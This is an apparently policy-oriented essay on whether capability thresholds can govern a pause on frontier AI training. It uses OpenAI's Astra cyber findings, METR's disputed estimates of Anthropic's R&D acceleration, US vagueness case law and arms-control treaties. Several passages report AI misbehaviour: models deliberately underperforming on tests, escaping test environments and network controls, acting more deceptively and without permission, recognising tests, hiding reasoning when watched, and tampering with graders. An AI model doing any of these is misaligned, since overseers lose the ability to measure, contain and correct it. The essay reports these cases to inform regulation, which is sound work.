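Developers can test a model during training rather than rely only on forecasts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that companies typically plan to evaluate models during training as well as before and after deployment. A 2023 version of OpenAI's policy called for tests at each doubling of compute.

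Testing each time compute doubles leaves long gaps near the end of a run. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the last four tests fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. If a dangerous ability appears on day 60, nobody finds out for 40 days. Testing every five days would cut that delay to five days at most, but a thorough assessment can take longer than that, so these would have to be quick tests that the developer uses to decide when to stop for a thorough one.

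A checkpoint from pretraining also hasn't had the post-training that brings out many of its abilities. To test for them, an evaluator has to post-train a copy, and if the model is too capable, this creates the very model the law forbids. Even then, the evaluator may miss some abilities. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 policy, argued that no small team can draw out everything that internet users eventually will, so developers should set their thresholds with a safety margin. 80,000 Hours adds that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good score would have prevented their deployment.

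Tests can miss problems even in a finished model. In July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that staff using a new model for long tasks had seen failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't caught. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned.

### When OpenAI knew about Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows how this works in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days and the opinions of experts. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

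- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High at most. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, but kept developing the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that some Astra training and evaluations already met the requirements, while many other workloads were still on hold. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra.

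OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that took control of the computer outside the browser when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

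OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company wouldn't give a release date. Two days later, on 3 September, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers and reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

A law against training any model at the Critical level could have prevented Astra from being made only if someone had predicted before training that it would go beyond High. OpenAI knew more about Astra than any regulator could have, and by its own account it reached even its tentative conclusion only on 6 August.

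If the law had applied as soon as the developer couldn't rule out the ability, all further training of Astra would have had to stop on 7 August. If it had required a finding that the model had the ability, OpenAI could legally have restarted its large run on 28 August and would have had to stop it again four days later. The second wording would have allowed 25 more days of training on a model that could already do much of what the law was meant to prevent.

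Neither version would have stopped the release, because releasing a model isn't training it. The law would need a separate provision on whether the developer must delete a forbidden model, must store it securely without using it, or may keep using it.

An earlier trigger would have worked better. If the law had forbidden further training once any model reached High, OpenAI would have had to stop in February, about six months before the first warning about Astra. This trigger provides the same kind of margin as a low compute limit and has the same drawback, since it would also have stopped every later model that never came near Critical.

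### Safety cases for training runs

Supporters of capability standards can reply that nobody has to predict a model's exact abilities. A regulator could require the developer to show before the run that training will be safe, and to keep showing it as the run proceeds. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and safety-critical industries have long used it. Anthropic extends the idea to training, saying that a safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system.

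On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would require a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review it, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition would block the run. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

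A safety case can hold even if the developer doesn't know much about what the model will be able to do. If the developer trains the model on computers with no internet connection and someone monitors what it does, the run may be safe even if the model turns out to be Critical. A developer may also be able to stop a run quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control system at OpenAI that can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

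But a barrier that contains GPT-5.6 Sol may not contain a model that finds new flaws in well-protected systems, so a developer relying on containment still needs an upper estimate of the model's abilities. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, and OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. In September, a model in training got past its network controls again.

The other parts of a safety case have a similar weakness. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date, but later in September it cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was more deceptive in tests and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI found this by testing the model after training it. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about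 half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to the Indian Express, and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An engineer can base the safety case for a new aircraft on the tested behaviour of its parts, but a developer who expects new abilities to emerge, and doesn't know which, has much less evidence to use.

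A law would also have to say what the safety case must prove. If the developer only has to show that it can contain the model, the law permits very capable models under certain conditions, which defeats a pause meant to keep such models from existing. If the developer has to show that the model will stay below the forbidden level, it needs the same uncertain forecast as before, but doubt now counts against the developer. That would make a capability standard work before training, but it would probably stop most runs at the frontier. The easiest runs to defend would be those that repeat a known method, use no more compute than an existing model that has passed its tests, and have a predicted loss no lower than that model's.

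## How would a disputed capability finding be settled?

Competent evaluators can disagree about what a model can do even after they have tested it. Sometimes they disagree only about scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The difference came from how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes instead of failures raises the time horizon. If a law had forbidden further training of any model with a horizon above 40 hours, further training of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal on the lowest figure and illegal on the other two, even if everyone agreed about what the model had done in each attempt.

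How to count a test result obtained by cheating depends on the law's purpose. A model that passes a programming task by tampering with the grading software hasn't shown that it can program. But if lawmakers are worried about models that get around controls, the tampering is itself evidence of danger.

The software around a model also affects its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the set-up it uses to compare models from different companies, and at 99.9% with a set-up that includes features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model has in front of it as it works. A common set-up is better for ranking models, but a ban should probably use the higher score, because a criminal or a careless company would give the model the best tools available.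 Under that rule, though, somebody could make a legal model illegal by writing better software for it, without any further training.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic, METR and several commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which roughly means that AI has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. It is a company's warning sign and not a legal ban, but a law could use the same wording.

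The dispute goes back to a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with a private one that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

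In September, the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 still treated the threshold as not met. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7 times.

On 2 November, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned share offering to say that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not current ones. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that data on the pace of progress arrive late, so the company might not notice a large acceleration until after it had happened. The November statement is about the near future, so it is compatible with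 the September statement, which was about the present.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and holding around fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

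Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including an assessment of where it stood under its policy. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

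### One threshold, several answers

The outcome could depend entirely on how "attributable" is read. One reading requires AI alone to have doubled the pace. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. For AI alone to double it, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old rate, because 80% of an increase of 1.25 is 1. On this reading, METR's central figures put Anthropic slightly below the threshold. If the standard requires only that the pace has doubled, mainly because of AI, the same figures put Anthropic over the threshold.

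The numbers also depend on which models count. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
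| METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR gave two possible explanations for why the result was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caution that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

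Some critics doubted that outsiders could draw any firm conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish replied in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

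Other critics attributed the progress to growing spending on compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Dean Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that training isn't the only use of compute. When Claude writes code, designs experiments or generates training data for Anthropic, it uses inference compute, which AI companies have increased enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball now works at OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, though he was writing in a personal capacity. His point is sound, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is below the threshold. If Anthropic buys more chips to run more copies of Claude for research, both the chips and Claude contribute to the result, and the policy's phrase doesn't specify how to divide the credit.

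Ball also distinguished "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and develops its successor on its own. He saw plenty of evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. A law against strong recursion would therefore lead to a different finding than a law against a doubled pace, even if the drafters of both had the same danger in mind.

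### Which evidence counts?

A court, regulator or expert panel would first have to decide which evidence to rely on. The main pieces of evidence in the Anthropic case give very different figures.

Staff opinion gives the highest estimate of how much AI speeds up work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. People answered them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing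 the small sample and the framing of the questions. That report had used the survey to support a reassuring conclusion, so METR's doubts about surveys haven't always favoured the same side.

Output is easier to count than opinion, and Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagreed with him. His estimate is also for output per researcher, while the threshold concerns the company's progress.

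Benchmarks come closest to measuring progress, but they favour tasks that are easy to check. An adjudicator could reasonably rely mainly on the benchmark trend and use the other evidence to judge whether AI caused the progress. A law could also specify in advance the index, the baseline period and the models to include. This would turn much of the standard into a rule and give developers a reason to do well or badly on that index.

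A court could handle confidential evidence more easily than METR can. Anthropic declined a few of METR's requests for data. A court could order the company to comply, examine trade secrets in private, and count anything withheld without good reason against the company. But the adjudicator also needs experts, and few are both qualified and independent. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The notes to a September episode of the podcast ChinaTalk refer to METR's "monopoly on trust". If a ban depended on a single evaluator, each developer would have a strong interest in discrediting that evaluator.

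### When the burden moves

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The law also has to specify how much doubt to allow. American courts use "more likely than not" in most civil cases, "clear and convincing evidence" in some more serious ones, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal trials. Only the first corresponds to a definite probability, just over 50%. For illustration, suppose "clear and convincing" means 75%.

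Suppose a law forbids further training once the pace has doubled. METR estimates that the pace has increased by a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the pace has at least doubled. This calculation doesn't account for doubts about the index or about how much of the increase AI caused.

| Who has to prove their case | Probability required | Probability on the evidence | Result |
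|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, that the pace has doubled | Over 50% | 40% | Training continues |
| Regulator, that the pace has doubled | 75% | 40% | Training continues |
| Developer, that it has not doubled | Over 50% | 60% | Training continues |
| Developer, that it has not doubled | 75% | 60% | Training stops |

Moving the burden of proof changes the result here if the standard is 75%, because neither side can reach that level and whoever has the burden loses. If the standard is only "more likely than not", the side with 60% wins either way. So lawmakers who want doubt to count against the developer have to give it the burden and require strong proof.

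The definition of "attributable" can reverse the result again. If the pace must reach 2.25 times the old rate before AI's own contribution counts as a doubling, the same assumptions give about a 20% chance of reaching that pace. The developer can then show with 80% probability that it is below the threshold, so training continues even under the strictest row of the table.

The burden of proof also affects whether a developer benefits from secrecy. If the regulator has to prove its case, the developer gains by disclosing as little as the law permits, because each redacted page makes the case harder to prove. If the developer has to prove that it is below the threshold, it will lose if the adjudicator can't see its evidence. McCandlish's reasons for redacting would then be reasons to show the material to the adjudicator in private. Because the developer has nearly all the information, this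 is perhaps the best argument for putting the burden on it.

One objection to putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it can be impossible to prove a model lacks an ability. Even if a thousand attempts to draw out the ability fail, the regulator can always suggest another. A fair law would therefore have to say how much testing is enough. A developer that completed a fixed set of tests without finding the ability would then have met its burden, unless the regulator produced specific evidence that the model had it.

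### What happens to the model meanwhile

METR's assessment took eleven weeks. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 21 weeks. The Indian Express reports that the company completed two unreleased models, code-named Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October, so the subject of the inquiry changed during the assessment. A court case with appeals could take years, and by then a ruling on the original model might no longer matter.

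The law therefore needs a rule for the period before the dispute is settled, and the usual American one is poorly suited to this. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that someone who wants a temporary order before trial must show, among other things, that they are likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. A regulator with a 40% chance of winning would fail this test, so the developer could keep training even if the possible harm was irreversible.

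Congress could write a different test for AI, such as an automatic suspension when a designated evaluator reports a substantial chance that a model exceeds the capability threshold. If the model turned out to be harmless, the suspension would have delayed the developer by some weeks. To shorten the delay, the law could set a deadline for the decision, though a short one would favour whichever side had better evidence at the start. The law should also limit who can trigger a suspension, or competitors would file complaints to slow each other down.

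Suspending training may not be enough. If the concern is that AI is speeding up research, existing models can continue to do so while training is paused. An interim order could bar the developer from using the disputed model for research, require the developer to store it securely, or both. Deleting the model at this stage would be a mistake because it is the main evidence.

### Would a ban on "superintelligence" be too vague?

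A criminal law raises a further difficulty in the United States, where the Constitution's guarantee of due process makes such a law void if it is too vague. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made state contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Wages varied, and nobody could say how large a locality was, so people of ordinary intelligence had to guess what the law required.

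The Court later put more emphasis on a second danger, that police and prosecutors will decide for themselves whom to punish. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a California law that required people wandering the streets to show the police "credible and reliable" identification. The law didn't say what would satisfy an officer, so each officer could decide.

Suppose Congress made it a crime to train "a superintelligence" without defining the term. (The wording of the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a separate matter.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A system that outdid every expert at every mental task would clearly qualify. It is much less clear whether a model that outdid every mathematician but couldn't run a small shop would, so a developer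 could train one without knowing whether it was committing a crime. Selective prosecution is also a serious danger, because there are few frontier developers and officials may have political reasons to favour some of them. A court would probably find such a law too vague, at least for models near the boundary.

The case closest to AI is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law gave much longer sentences to people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine how a crime such as burglary is ordinarily committed and decide whether that was risky enough, rather than look at what the defendant had done. The Court held that uncertainty about both the ordinary crime and the level of risk required made that definition too vague. It added that it saw no general problem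 with laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did.

That distinction creates a dilemma for a ban on training. A ban on finished models gives a jury a real model to judge but comes too late. Under a ban on training that is *likely to produce* a superintelligence, the jury would have to imagine a model that doesn't exist and decide whether it would be intelligent enough to count. The government could answer that the training run is real, with a known size and method, so the jury would be judging the risk of actual conduct, as it does when somebody drives at 150 km/h. That answer might succeed if experts could forecast a model's capabilities reasonably well from the features of its training run, but it is weaker while such forecasts are as uncertain as they are now.

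Congress could reduce the risk that a court strikes down the law as vague. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in laws that regulate business and in laws with civil penalties, partly because companies can study a law and may be able to ask officials what it means. The Court also said that requiring proof of intent can make a law less vague. An intent requirement would help less here, because a developer can't know that it is training a superintelligence if nobody has settled what one is.

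A better option is for Congress to make it a crime to disobey a regulator's order, rather than to violate the broad standard itself. The regulator could apply the standard, decide that a particular run is too dangerous, and order the company to stop it. The company could challenge the regulator's finding in court, but it couldn't claim that it didn't know what the order required.

A narrower definition would also help. A ban could use one like OpenAI's Critical level, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. An expert can observe those acts. Parties would still dispute what counts as "well-protected", but courts regularly deal with that much uncertainty.

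### Courts already apply standards

Supporters of capability standards can point out that people go to prison for recklessness, which in many American states means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. No statute gives a percentage for "substantial". In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, and Justice Holmes wrote that a man's fate often depends on whether he correctly estimates some matter of degree. If a trader can face prison for misjudging what is reasonable, it seems odd to let an AI company with far better advisers argue that "dangerous" is too hard to interpret.

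The comparison shows that a vague standard can still work. But jurors know from experience what dangerous driving looks like, and they will usually agree about an ordinary case. They don't yet have such experience with frontier models, so under a ban on dangerous models they would at first have to rely on experts, who in the Anthropic dispute could defend figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Courts and regulators can record what they learn, though. A regulator could publish examples of models that it considers well below the line, well above it and close to it. Each decided case would then settle a question for later developers. One ruling on Anthropic's threshold could establish that unreleased models count, and another could determine how to treat progress that came from more inference compute. The standard would become more like a rule, and each later case would take less work to decide.

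Court decisions have made American competition law more definite in this way. In 1911 the Supreme Court read the ban on restraints of trade as covering only unreasonable ones, a very open standard. Later decisions made price-fixing agreements between competitors automatically illegal, so a lawyer can now quickly tell whether such an agreement is allowed. A single decision can also clarify a vague law. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court limited a vague fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks rather than strike it down.

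But precedent doesn't always make a vague standard clear. Before *Johnson*, the Court tried to explain the "serious potential risk" clause in four cases over nine years, and lower courts still disagreed about what it meant. Courts also get a steady supply of fraud and price-fixing cases, whereas a pause would apply to only a few developers, who would have fewer new models to dispute. By the time a court decided how to measure one generation of models, developers might have changed their methods enough to make the ruling useless.

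A precedent also has to include the reasons for the decision. The public version of METR's assessment would be a poor precedent because other companies can read the conclusion but not most of the evidence, so they couldn't work out whether their own models had crossed the capability threshold. Regulators would have to publish enough reasoning to guide other developers without teaching them how to speed up their research, but McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests that the same details often do both.

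The first case is the hardest because, as the Supreme Court held in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), a court can't unexpectedly widen a criminal law and apply the wider version to something the defendant has already done. The first developer to train a model in a grey area might therefore go free after the model already exists, and only other developers would learn from the ruling in time. This is tolerable for price-fixing, but less so when a single model could do irreversible harm.

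## What happened when earlier treaties and safety laws faced the same choice?

No government has enforced a ban on frontier AI training, so evidence about how well rules and standards work has to come from other fields. Arms-control treaties have limited the power of nuclear tests and the size of warships. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, but also lists specific chemicals for inspectors. American emissions law relied on a laboratory test, which Volkswagen cheated on for years.

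### A precise limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons came from bargaining, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state raised that to 150 overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir from the Soviet side, reports that officials had already printed the treaty with a blank space for the number. The limit didn't take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the United States tested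 new warheads at two to seven times the threshold, assuming that the Soviet Union was doing the same. AI developers would have a similar reason to rush through large training runs before a compute limit began.

A kiloton limit looks as exact as a compute limit, but yield is an output. A weapons designer can only predict it, and the other country had to infer it from seismic waves with a formula of this form:

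seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

Analysts estimate A and B from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction accounts for differences in geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known about this problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

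A mistake in the correction multiplies every estimate by the same factor. Suppose B is 0.8, the true bias is 0.4 and analysts correct for only 0.2. They will overestimate yields by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.8), or about 1.8, and a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like one of 267. In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific panel similarly recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it didn't want to miss a violation. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

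Many seismologists thought the accusations were wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed them on a failure to allow properly for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted a correction for geology to avoid confronting Moscow, and that this made 300-kiloton tests count as legal. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of past explosions. For the four that a Norwegian station had measured in a suitable way, the seismic readings agreed with the published yields to within about 30%. This supports the seismologists, although the sample is small and the yields came from the accused party.

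The estimates also had random errors, which officials described as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or lower, although Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the uncertainty would let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. The uncertainty was a bigger problem for a country that obeyed the treaty but tested close to the limit. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the bias correction is right.

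| True yield | Chance of reading above 150 kilotons, factor-of-2 error | Same, factor-of-1.3 error |
|---|---|---|
| 115 kilotons | 23% | 2% |
| 140 kilotons | 42% | 30% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | over 99.9% |

The Reagan administration insisted on an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes it. They estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens, to within a claimed factor of 1.3. In 1988, with Soviet scientists watching, CORRTEX measured an American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140. The State Department declared the test legal. It was probably right, since the table shows that a 140-kiloton test would measure above the limit almost a third of the time.

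A new protocol settled the dispute in 1990. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, it allowed on-site measurement of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection above 35 kilotons. The two governments had also agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could demand consultations about them. In a form of drift, the limit mattered less by 1990 than it had in 1974, because more accurate missiles and better ways of extrapolating from small tests had reduced the military need for large ones.

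Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete ban on nuclear tests, think opponents of further limits exaggerated the uncertainty in the measurements because they wanted to go on testing. In their view, poor measurement was never the main obstacle. A government that wanted to leave an AI pause could likewise exaggerate the uncertainty in any doubtful measurement. For example, an inspector who doesn't know whether chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers can be wrong by a factor of two about training compute.

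The closest AI equivalent of a yield limit is a limit on test scores, which a developer can predict but not choose. Repeating one test doesn't remove a bias that affects every attempt, just as recording more Soviet explosions didn't remove the bias caused by geology. Combining different methods helps more. If three methods each have an independent factor-of-two error, their combined error is a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. For AI, this would be a reason to combine, say, a benchmark, a supervised attack on a real system and records of how staff use the model. These might still share a bias if the model recognised all three as tests.

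### Banning a purpose and inspecting a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a standard for its prohibition and a rule for most of its inspections. The treaty defines toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medical research and protection against chemical weapons. The type and quantity of chemical must also be consistent with the purpose, so testing gas masks would not justify a laboratory holding a tonne of nerve agent.

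Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Water companies may use chlorine to kill bacteria, but anyone who releases it to hurt people is using a chemical weapon, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. A list of forbidden substances couldn't distinguish between these uses or cover a poison nobody has invented yet.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists of chemicals, called schedules, that set rules for declarations and inspections. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. Countries must declare facilities that make them and admit inspectors. Laboratories that synthesise less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt. OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unlisted chemical can therefore be a weapon,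 and some uses of listed chemicals are legal.

The lists can still fall badly out of date. Soviet chemists developed a group of nerve agents called Novichoks during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) report in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but left them out of the negotiations for fear of exposing intelligence sources and publicizing a new poison. Nobody added a chemical to the schedules for more than twenty years. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after spraying herself with it from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility.

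The Novichok attack was illegal under the general-purpose criterion even though the agent wasn't listed. Countries also had to declare any facility used mainly to develop chemical weapons, whether or not the chemicals were listed. But the stricter rules on regular declarations and inspections for Schedule 1 chemicals didn't apply to Novichoks. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018, and Russia submitted a rival proposal covering other chemicals. The OPCW's executive council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected to it in April, which sent the decision to a conference of all member states. Russia dropped its most disputed item in September. The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

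That took 600 days from the first proposal, even though the negotiators used the treaty's fast procedure for technical changes. Under *Article XV Amendments*, members have 90 days to object to a recommendation, and the change normally takes effect 180 days after they are notified of its approval, so those two steps alone take 270 days. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a compute limit would loosen about 19-fold in 600 days. At threefold a year, the lowest estimate discussed earlier, it would loosen about sixfold.

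The wording of a list also affects how easy it is to avoid. The 2019 changes define two Novichok families by a general chemical structure, so a chemist can't avoid the listing by altering a side chain within the specified range. Another entry names only a single compound, and Costanzi and Koblentz warned that someone could make a close relative that no entry covered. In August 2020, two months after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been an unlisted Novichok of that general kind. That poisoning, too, fell under the ban on chemical weapons despite the gap in the lists.

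Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to apply a general prohibition, and recommends that governments reaffirm the general-purpose criterion, which bans toxic chemicals based on their intended use, whether or not they are listed. This design is useful for a pause because an outdated list weakens inspection without making the forbidden conduct legal. A law could likewise use compute to decide which training runs to inspect and a separate prohibition to decide which are illegal.

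The Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibition itself is harder to copy because it depends on what a chemical is for. A tonne of sarin has hardly any plausible peaceful use, but a company that trained a model able to attack power grids could honestly say it was trying to build a better programmer. A pause would therefore have to forbid the capability regardless of purpose, which raises all the problems of testing and forecasting. It would also require frontier AI companies to give up their main product, whereas chemical companies lose very little by giving up nerve agents.

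### Warships built to the limit

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race to build battleships. It capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. New ones could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 16 inches. In HistoryCentral's copy of the treaty, Article XI limits other warships, except aircraft carriers, to 10,000 tons, and Article XII limits their guns to 8 inches.

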